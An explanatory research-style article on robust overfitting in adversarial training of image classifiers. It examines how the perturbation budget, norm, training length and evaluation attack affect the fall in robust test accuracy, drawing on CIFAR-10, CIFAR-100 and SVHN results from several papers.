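# When robust overfitting occurs: perturbation budget, model capacity, training length and dataset scale

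## Adversarial training and how a decline in robust accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat or truck. Small deliberate changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to see, can make an ordinary classifier return the wrong class. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm alters each training picture, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's loss (the number that training is meant to reduce). The network then learns from the altered pictures instead of the originals.

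Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered pictures that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeatedly found that, after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while robust accuracy on test pictures, which the network has never trained on, drops and stays down. They called this robust overfitting. It rarely happens in ordinary training, where practitioners routinely train large networks until they fit the training set almost perfectly, and accuracy on new pictures tends to rise slowly throughout.

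The size of the decline depends on how much the attack may change an input, how large the network is, how long it trains and how much data it trains on. Comparing runs that differ in any of these takes care, because the usual measure can easily exaggerate or hide the decline.

### The objective and the perturbation budget

Ordinary training looks for weights θ, the adjustable numbers in the network, that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second optimization inside the first:

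$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the network, ℓ the loss and δ the perturbation, or change to the pixels. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, a sum over the training examples replaces the expectation. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting sum close to zero, no permitted attack could fool the network on those examples. This guarantee covers only the training pictures, so it does not rule out robust overfitting, which concerns the network's performance on other pictures.

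The set Δ contains every perturbation whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size is commonly measured with either the ℓ∞ norm or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by up to 8 levels. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), includes this condition in its definition of the perturbation set.

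Budgets in the two norms can't be converted into one another. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a data set of small images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8 levels produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 443/255, while the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 128/255. Spread evenly, that budget allows a shift of little more than 2 levels per value, but an attacker could also use all of it to move a single value by 128 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A robust accuracy of 70% under one norm therefore can't be compared directly with 50% under the other.

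### Finding the perturbation

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss, and moves every value by the full ε in that direction, in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

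$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

For example, with a perturbation limit ε of 8 levels and a step size α of 2, the perturbation of one pixel value might start at a random +3. While the gradient is positive, the perturbation goes to +5, then +7, then +9, which is clipped to +8. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers it to +6. For the ℓ2 norm, each step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the perturbation back to length ε if it is longer. The number after the attack's name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 has ten steps.

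Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that adversarial training with an N-step attack typically takes N times as long as ordinary training, because each step needs its own gradient computation. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues supported using PGD despite the extra time. They picked individual images, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The attack ended at many points that were far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds. This has held up tolerably for well-tuned PGD but less well for the short, fixed-step version in common use, which matters for the measurements below.

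### The reference run on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Experiments on it often use the same training recipe, with small variations. Training lasts 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The optimizer is stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images and a weight decay (a mild penalty on large weights) of 0.0005. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The attack during training is PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network is usually a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network with 18 layers) or a Wide ResNet. WRN-28-10 is a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard number of channels in each.

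Rice and colleagues ran this recipe on a WRN-28-10 and attacked the test images with PGD-10 at the same budget after every epoch. Nothing looked wrong for the first 100 epochs. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, robust test accuracy jumped to its peak of 56.8%. It then fell while the robust training loss continued to decrease, and it averaged 48.6% over the last five epochs. The finished network was therefore less robust than the one available nearly 100 epochs earlier, which had taken half the computation to train.

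While robust accuracy fell, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% at the robust peak to 86.6% at the end. The same happened with a ResNet-18 at the same budget on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and on SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers.

| Data set | Highest robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, last five epochs | Difference | Clean accuracy at the peak | Clean accuracy at the end |
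|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% ± 0.41 | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% ± 0.39 | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% ± 0.40 | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |

*Results of Rice and colleagues, PGD-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255. The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs.*

Measured in percentage points, the CIFAR-100 network lost less robust accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network. But its robust accuracy was much lower before the drop, so it lost a larger share, almost a quarter compared with about a seventh on CIFAR-10.

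Clean accuracy alone does not reveal the decline in robust accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) identifies individual test images that lost their robustness between the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest robust accuracy and the final checkpoint. The network still classifies these images correctly when nobody attacks them, but the margin, the distance a perturbation must cover before the prediction flips, has shrunk. The paper attributes this to the network fitting noise in the training set.

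*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reproduces the curve, with the same spike after epoch 100 and the same subsequent decline, for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10 and attacked with PGD-20. The pattern does not seem to be specific to stochastic gradient descent. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports robust overfitting in several CIFAR-10 runs with Muon, a newer optimizer that orthogonalizes its weight updates. Muon improved much faster early in training but did not prevent the late decline. By epochs 10 to 15, it had reached 40–44% accuracy on a measure that counts an image as correct only if it survives attacks in several norms, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent.

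### Two gaps that sound alike

Write R_test(t) for robust accuracy on the test pictures after epoch t, R_train(t) for robust accuracy on the training pictures, and T for the last epoch. The best-final gap is

$$\max_{t}\,R_{\text{test}}(t)\;-\;R_{\text{test}}(T)$$

and for the reference run it comes to 56.8 − 48.6 = 8.2 points. Rice and colleagues replace the last term with the mean of the last five epochs, which steadies it; other researchers take the final checkpoint as it stands.

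The robust generalization gap, R_train(t) − R_test(t), is the difference between robust training and test accuracy at the same point in training. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 without explicit regularization to almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. If its robust test accuracy was close to the levels in the table above, the gap was about 50 percentage points.

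Robust overfitting requires a sustained fall in robust test accuracy while the robust training loss is still falling, so neither a large generalization gap nor a large best-final gap is enough to show it. If a network's robust training accuracy climbs from 60% to 95% while its robust test accuracy stays at 50%, the generalization gap grows from 10 points to 45, but the best-final gap is zero because test accuracy never fell. If training becomes unstable and robust accuracy collapses on both the training and test sets, the best-final gap is large, but the network is not overfitting because its fit to the training data is no longer improving.

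Neither gap measures how well a network performs. Rice and colleagues tried strong penalties on the size of the weights. With the strongest, the training and test curves coincided, showing essentially no overfitting, but the network was also less robust because the penalty kept it from learning much. A report of a smaller gap should always include the two accuracies used to compute it.

### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

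Networks trained with a single-step attack such as FGSM sometimes lose nearly all their robustness within an epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, starting each FGSM step from the unaltered image. The network reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy against a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Starting each step from a random point inside the budget, with a step size of 10/255, raised robust accuracy to 46.06%. Increasing the step size to 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%.

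*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as overfitting to the weaker attack, not to the training set. Around epoch 13 of one run, accuracy under FGSM rose sharply on both training and test images, while accuracy under PGD-10 on the test images plunged. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured the change at shorter intervals. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. With checkpoints every 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%.

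Clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls in both catastrophic and robust overfitting, so those two curves alone cannot distinguish them. Speed helps, since catastrophic overfitting takes an epoch and robust overfitting takes dozens. Running a strong attack on the training images is a clearer test, which follows from the distinction Rice and colleagues draw. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails on the training images too, whereas after robust overfitting it does very well on them and loses accuracy only on test images, under the same kind of attack it was trained against.

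The same type of network can show either catastrophic or robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on the 200-epoch schedule, a step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. Lowering the step size to 7/255 prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy still fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%, which is robust overfitting.

### Noise and the choice of the best checkpoint

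The best-final gap is the highest robust accuracy reached during training minus the final robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, so the highest value is usually inflated by chance, while the final value is a typical one. Some gap therefore appears even when there is no underlying decline.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap noise alone can produce. Suppose that robust accuracy has no trend and that 100 checkpoints give independent, normally distributed readings around a single mean. Real checkpoints are not independent, so the result is only an illustration. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest of 100 such readings as 5.015 standard deviations. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the largest should lie about half that distance, or 2.5 standard deviations, above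 the mean. In the reference run, the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 0.41 points, so noise of that size would produce a gap of about 1 point, compared with the observed gap of 8.2 points.

The checkpoints are not fully independent. Each inherits nearly all its weights from the one before, so the random errors of neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, and 100 checkpoints are equivalent to fewer than 100 independent draws. With ten draws, the bias falls to 0.6 points. However, the standard deviation of 0.41 was measured at the end of training, when the learning rate is lowest, and accuracy may vary more near the peak. To account for all 8.2 points, the standard deviation would have to be about 3.3, eight times the measured value, so the decline in the reference run is real.

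Smaller gaps warrant more caution. On SVHN with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, Rice and colleagues report a fall in robust accuracy from 74.8% to 73.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. By the same reckoning, chance could account for about 0.7 of those 1.2 points.

In the same set of experiments, a large gap arose mostly from noise. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 plus a large set of extra images that another classifier had labelled. Robust accuracy peaked at 59.8% and averaged 52.9% at the end. This gap of 6.9 points was slightly larger than that of the CIFAR-100 network, which got steadily worse. But the smoothed curve here was fairly flat, and the standard deviation over the last five epochs was 4.32 points. With that much scatter, the highest of just ten independent draws would be expected to lie 6 to 7 points above the mean. Rice and colleagues attribute the gap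 mostly to this variance rather than to overfitting.

Choosing the checkpoint on separate images reduces the effect of luck with the test images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, picked the ResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on them, and measured 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Picking the checkpoint on the test set itself gave 53.3%, so luck with the test images added at most a few tenths of a point in that run. However, the weights are also slightly better at some epochs than at others, and a validation set will find those epochs too. Stopping at one of them is legitimate for someone who wants a good network. To measure a decline, it would be fairer to compare an average over several epochs around the peak with the average at the end.

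### Runs that stop too soon

A gap of zero can also be misleading if training ended before robust accuracy had time to decline. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds to the clean loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Its default schedule cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and stops at 100. Rice and colleagues used TRADES at 8/255 to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each on this schedule and on the 200-epoch one. Robust accuracy clearly declined in all four runs except the ResNet-18 on the short schedule. Their likely explanation is that the short schedule acted as early stopping, and that the smaller network's limited capacity also helped prevent a decline.

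The public TRADES code stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate cut. In the reproduction by Rice and colleagues, this was the best checkpoint of the run. Stopping there affected how people ranked methods. TRADES had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, which was seen as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. But plain PGD training reached 57.7% under the same attack when stopped at its own best checkpoint. Much of the apparent advance came from comparing TRADES near its peak with PGD training well past its peak.

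### The attack used for evaluation

All the figures so far depend on the attack used, since robust accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. The attack's implementation also matters. The early-stopped network that scored 57.7% under the PGD-20 code from TRADES scored 56.8% under the PGD code of Rice and colleagues.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the weakness of standard PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes. With a fixed step size, the attack gets stuck at mediocre perturbations however long it runs. When the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow,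 and the image is counted as robust even though a better attack might easily fool the network.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically; one uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the network's confidence. The third, FAB, is a gradient-based attack of a different design, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack nearly always gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

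Dong and colleagues applied several attacks to one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the 200-epoch recipe, so their results show how the choice of attack affects the gap. C&W-1000 in the table is a thousand-step attack that targets the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class.

| Attack at 8/255 (ℓ∞) | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.64% | 44.92% | 7.72 |
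| PGD-1000 | 51.22% | 42.74% | 8.48 |
| C&W-1000 | 50.11% | 43.63% | 6.48 |
| AutoAttack | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |

*Each gap is the best figure minus the final one. For C&W-1000 Dong and colleagues print a gap of 7.48, which does not match their own two accuracies.*

Robust accuracy declines under every attack, so the decline is not an artefact of weak evaluation, but its size varies. Switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack lowers the best checkpoint's accuracy by 4.9 points and the final checkpoint's by only 3.1, which narrows the gap between them. Selection may again explain part of this narrowing, because Dong and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, and a checkpoint chosen this way will have benefited slightly from chance on that particular attack. The AutoAttack gap of 5.90 points is therefore a lower bound, since another epoch may have scored above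 the chosen checkpoint's 47.74% under AutoAttack.

Stronger attacks sometimes widen the gap instead of shrinking it, so the older PGD figures can't be corrected by a fixed amount. In the table, the gap widened when PGD went from 10 to 1,000 steps. For the SVHN network of Dong and colleagues, it was 8.37 points under AutoAttack and 7.54 under PGD-10. A difference of a point or two between gaps from separate studies may come entirely from the attack.

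## Perturbation budget: where the decline begins and where it weakens

With a budget ε of zero, the attack can't change the image, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, in which test accuracy rarely falls. With a budget of 8/255, the reference run on CIFAR-10 lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy. The decline must begin somewhere between the two, and several groups have studied how it depends on ε by training the same network many times with different values.

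### Budgets from 0 to 10/255

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, ran the widest set of experiments. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 that applies normalization and activation before each convolution instead of after) on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets ε of 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 levels out of 255. Their standard schedule is the usual 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy did not decline when ε was small but clearly did when ε was large. The same happened on CIFAR-100, on SVHN, with a WRN-34-10, and when they raised an ℓ2 budget from 0 to 160/255.

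These runs tested each network at the same attack budget used to train it, and this choice can change the result. Suppose that, late in training, the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction on some test image shrinks from 9/255 to 5/255. An attack at 2/255 fails both before and after, so a network trained and tested at that budget shows no loss of robust accuracy on this image. An attack at 8/255 fails before and succeeds after, so it registers a loss. Testing every network at 8/255 could therefore show a decline that does not exist at the network's training budget. It could also hide a decline, because a network trained at a very small budget may have almost no robustness at 8/255 at any point in training, and an accuracy near zero cannot fall much further.

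Dong and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε in both PGD training and TRADES, as part of an argument that robust overfitting comes from memorizing unsuitable labels. Neither method produced robust overfitting when ε was small. So the lack of a decline at small budgets does not seem to depend on whether the network learns the labels from attacked images, as in PGD training, or from clean ones, as in TRADES.

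Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, report the same dependence on ε under quite different conditions. They trained a WRN-28-5 for 1,000 epochs on a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set (5,000 images), using Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001 and no weight decay. A small training set and a long run both make overfitting more likely, yet the decline still vanished at small budgets. However, they list PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255 as the test attack for this group of experiments and note no exception for runs with a smaller training budget. If those networks did face 8/255, their curves do not measure the same thing as those of Yu and colleagues, which makes the agreement between the two studies weaker evidence that the decline depends on ε.

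In another experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang found that the budget matters even without any attack during training. They perturbed the 5,000 images once, using PGD-10 against a network that was already robust, and kept the original labels. They then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the network overfitted markedly, with test accuracy falling after its peak, which did not happen with the unperturbed images. Random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, a strength they chose to make the test error comparable. At least in this set-up, a large change to the pixels is therefore not enough to cause the decline, and it seems to matter that the change is adversarial.

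None of these three papers gives a budget at which the decline begins; they only distinguish small budgets from large ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) narrows the range a little by comparing budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The decline became more severe as ε grew. At 2/255 the paper describes it as "relatively less pronounced" but does not say it is absent.

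The studies therefore agree on the direction of the effect and roughly on its size at the two ends of the range. At 2/255 there is little or no decline. At 8/255, PGD training of an 18-layer network produces a gap of nearly 8 points (7.9 under PGD-20 for Yu and colleagues, 7.7 under PGD-10 for Dong and colleagues). It remains unclear whether the decline at 2/255 is small or zero. Single runs may not settle this, because noise alone can produce a gap of about 1 point, enough to hide a real decline of half a point.

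For the same reason, the onset budget depends partly on how large a decline must be to count. A cutoff of 1 point gives a lower onset budget than a cutoff of 3 points. The results fit a gradual onset between 2/255 and 8/255 at least as well as a sharp threshold. This uncertainty matters for ImageNet, where experiments commonly use 4/255, which is within that range.

### A large generalization gap without a decline

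The robust generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy at one point in training, appears at smaller budgets than the decline in robust test accuracy. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and Gao (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks with budgets from 0 to 8/255. They found a large gap at 2/255 that grew as the budget rose to 8/255. Judged by this gap alone, 2/255 would be a clear case of robust overfitting, although robust test accuracy falls little there, if at all.

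The two findings are compatible, since the generalization gap can widen without any fall in test accuracy. In other runs by Wang and colleagues, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), the gap grew throughout training, yet robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 epochs, which was half of the run. Robust test accuracy then fell after the first cut in the learning rate, jumped slightly at epoch 150 and levelled off.

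In measurements by Yu and colleagues, networks trained at small budgets fit their attacked training images well and still kept their robust test accuracy. When the attacked images were sorted by loss, most had a small loss at small budgets. At large budgets the losses were more spread out, with a considerable share of images at both ends. The heavy weight penalty used by Rice and colleagues, by contrast, prevented overfitting by keeping networks from fitting their training images closely.

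For any given network, robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the attack's budget grows, because the larger budget permits every perturbation that the smaller one does. Networks trained and tested at small budgets also usually reach a higher peak than those trained and tested at 8/255, so they have more accuracy to lose. A flat curve at 1/255 or 2/255 is therefore more informative than a flat curve where accuracy is already near the bottom of the scale.

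With the true labels, a perturbation budget of 2/255 causes little or no decline in robust test accuracy, but an experiment with random labels, an extreme case, suggests that it can still make PGD training much harder. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a network could reach high training accuracy only by memorizing the images one by one. PGD training succeeded at 1/255 but failed to converge at 2/255 and above. The networks had enough capacity, since TRADES could fit random labels even at 16/255. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients in PGD training.

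Early stopping can recover at most the best-final gap, so the gap between training and test performance calls for a different response. At 2/255, early stopping would gain very little because the last checkpoint is about as robust as the best one, even though both do worse on test images than on training images.

### Budgets above 8/255

Most experiments on CIFAR-10 stop at or near a budget of 8/255. Wei and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at 8, 12 and 16/255, using PGD-10 with a step size of a quarter of the budget. The decline in percentage points became smaller as the budget grew.

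| Training budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 | Best | Last | Gap | Gap as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11.1% |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 11.9% |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10.2% |

*Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Wei and colleagues. The last two columns follow from them by subtraction and division.*

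Wei and colleagues do not name the attack or the test budget behind these accuracies. The attack was probably about as strong as AutoAttack, because their accuracies at 8/255 are close to those AutoAttack gives for similar networks. Yu and colleagues report a fall from 48.0% to 42.1%, and Dong and colleagues report one from 47.7% to 41.8%. Each network was most likely tested at its own training budget, since the peak drops by 16.5 points between the first row and the last, which would be hard to explain if all three had faced the same 8/255 attack.

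If so, the networks in the lower rows had less robust accuracy to lose, and most of the apparent weakening disappears when each gap is divided by the network's peak. All three networks lost between 10% and 12% of their best robust accuracy. If the network trained at 16/255 had lost the same share as the one trained at 8/255, its gap would have been 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 observed. The lower peak therefore accounts for about 1.8 points of the 2.1-point difference between the two gaps.

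Another way to allow for the difference is to count only accuracy above 10%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that returns the same class for every picture is correct on 10% of them under any attack. The three networks lost 14%, 16% and 15% of their accuracy above this level, so the decline does not weaken on this scale.

Run-to-run variation also makes some of these rows hard to compare. Dong and colleagues repeated PGD training at 8/255 three times, and the gap under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.26 points. If the variation is similar here, the difference between 5.3 and 3.2 points is too large to be chance, but the difference between 5.3 and 4.6 is borderline. The shares of 10% to 12% are too close to distinguish, since a change of 0.26 points in the gap at 16/255 moves that network's share by almost one percentage point.

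Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller gap at very large budgets to the network learning fewer of the features that several classes share, which leaves it fewer to forget later. This is close to saying that the peak is lower, but it adds a claim about what the network failed to learn.

Whatever the mechanism, the gap in points must eventually shrink as the budget grows. At a budget of 127.5/255, half of the full range, the attacker can move every pixel value to the middle of the range, which turns all pictures into the same uniform grey. The network returns one class for that grey picture, so it can be robust on at most the 10% of test images that belong to this class. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot peak above 10% or fall by more than 10 points, and a network that has learned only to return a constant class loses none. Rising budgets lower the peak and leave less room for a decline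 long before this limit.

Very large budgets also break the other condition for robust overfitting, that robust training loss keeps falling. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, networks trained at 32/255 could no longer reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, even with the true labels. At 64/255, PGD training did not converge, and TRADES reached only about 50% accuracy on the training images. A small best-final gap at such budgets would mean that the network had failed to learn its training set, whereas at 2/255 the network learns it well and its robust test accuracy does not decline.

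Robust overfitting persists at 12/255 and 16/255, where the networks still lost robust accuracy after their peak. Wei and colleagues credit the observation that it lessens above 8/255 to two earlier papers, *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* and *CFA: Class-wise Calibrated Fair Adversarial Training*. Both share authors with their own paper, so the three reports are not three independent confirmations. The runs of Yu and colleagues do not settle whether robust overfitting lessens at larger budgets, because their largest ℓ∞ budget was 10/255, where it was still pronounced.

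### The ℓ2 norm

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about 3.5 times the usual ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or 0.50. Rice and colleagues also measured a smaller decline on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget, with a gap of 2.7 points compared with 8.2 in the reference run. But they used different networks for the two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the norm.

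Yu and colleagues trained the same two networks under both norms on three data sets, which removes the difficulty.

| Data set | Network | ℓ∞: best → last | ℓ∞ gap | ℓ2: best → last | ℓ2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 52.29% → 44.43% | 7.86 | 69.27% → 65.86% | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 55.57% → 47.37% | 8.20 | 71.57% → 69.99% | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 28.01% → 20.39% | 7.62 | 41.38% → 35.34% | 6.04 |
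| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 30.74% → 24.89% | 5.85 | 44.12% → 41.29% | 2.83 |
| SVHN | PreAct ResNet-18 | 52.88% → 45.29% | 7.59 | 66.68% → 64.75% | 1.93 |
| SVHN | WRN-34-10 | 55.72% → 50.44% | 5.28 | 67.29% → 65.18% | 2.11 |

*PGD training by Yu and colleagues. Robust accuracy under PGD-20, with budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 128/255 (ℓ2).*

The gap is smaller under the ℓ2 budget in all six pairs. The ordering is the same under AutoAttack, with differences between 0.8 and 4.5 points. The ℓ2 networks lose less even though they reach a higher peak, whereas the weakening above 8/255 comes from a lower peak. On CIFAR-10, the PreAct ResNet-18 lost 15% of its best robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget and 5% under the ℓ2 budget.

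The difference varies a good deal, though. On CIFAR-100, the PreAct ResNet-18 lost 6.0 points under the ℓ2 budget, nearly as much as the 7.6 it lost under the ℓ∞ budget. Robust overfitting can therefore still matter at the usual ℓ2 budget.

Part of the explanation may be that 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm is a milder attack than 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Spread evenly, the ℓ2 budget changes every value by 2.3 levels, so it includes every perturbation in an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255, and the ℓ2 attack is at least as strong as an ℓ∞ attack of that size. The ℓ2 budget can't be ranked against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in this way, because each includes some perturbations that the other excludes. But in the table, the same network peaks at 69% robust accuracy against the ℓ2 attack and 52% against the ℓ∞ attack, which suggests that the ℓ2 attack is easier to withstand.

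On this reading, the usual ℓ2 budget behaves like an ℓ∞ budget somewhere between 2.3/255 and 8/255. Its gap of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 falls, as expected, between the little or no gap at the lower ℓ∞ budget and the 7.9 points at the higher one. Other ℓ2 runs also fit this reading. Yu and colleagues tried budgets of 16, 32, 64, 128 and 160/255, and again found no decline at the small budgets and a marked one at the large budgets. Even the 160/255 budget, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than 3/255.

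Dong and colleagues found the reverse pattern for TRADES, with a larger decline under the ℓ2 budget than under the ℓ∞ budget. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and with TRADES, under both norms, and tested it with PGD-10. For PGD training, the decline was 7.7 points under the ℓ∞ budget and 3.1 under the ℓ2 budget, much as Yu and colleagues found. For TRADES, it was 2.8 points under the ℓ∞ budget and 4.2 under the ℓ2 budget.

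The ℓ∞ figure for TRADES is fairly reliable because it is an average over three runs and two other studies of 18-layer networks found similar gaps at 8/255. Yu and colleagues found a gap of 3.4 points under PGD-20, and Dong, Liu and Shang found one of 3.0 points under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 figure has no such support. The higher peak under the ℓ2 budget also accounts for some of the difference between the two figures, since TRADES lost 5.2% of its best robust accuracy in one norm and 5.9% in the other. Even so, TRADES does not show the threefold difference in relative loss between the norms that PGD training shows on CIFAR-10. The milder decline under the usual ℓ2 budget is well supported for PGD training, but it does not appear to be a general property of the ℓ2 norm.

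## Why the size of the perturbation matters: the proposed explanations

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD loses little or no robust accuracy late in training at a budget of 2/255, but nearly 8 points at 8/255. A larger perturbation must therefore change what the network learns in those late epochs. Researchers have variously attributed the decline to the labels, the images that are hardest for the network, those that are too easy for it, and the loss of features that several classes share. All of these explanations fit the fact that accuracy barely declines at small budgets, so that fact is weak evidence for any one of them.

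### Implicit label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang trace the decline to labels that no longer fit the pictures. Their argument has four premises:

1. An adversarial perturbation changes an image's true class probabilities, meaning how likely each class is given the pixels.
2. Adversarial training copies the label of the clean image to the perturbed one unchanged.
3. The mismatch between the copied labels and the true probabilities acts like wrong labels in the training set.
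4. Wrong labels cause overfitting.

Premise 2 describes standard practice. Premise 4 comes from research on ordinary training, where large networks memorize wrong labels and then do worse on new images. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on premises 1 and 3.

To illustrate premise 3, Dong, Liu and Shang imagine a training set of many copies of one unambiguous image, say of a cat. After the attack, the true probability of "cat" is 90%, and the other classes share the remaining 10% evenly. If someone drew labels for the perturbed copies from these probabilities, a tenth would get another class. The training set labels all of them "cat", so in this sense a tenth of the labels are wrong. An attack shifts every training image, so a 10% shift on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would count as at least 5,000 wrong labels.

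The comparison with wrong labels may overstate the damage. Studies of label noise usually give some images the wrong class, such as "truck" for a cat, but in the example every copy keeps its most probable label. A network that learned these labels perfectly would be overconfident, giving "cat" a probability near 100% instead of 90%, but it would still choose the right class.

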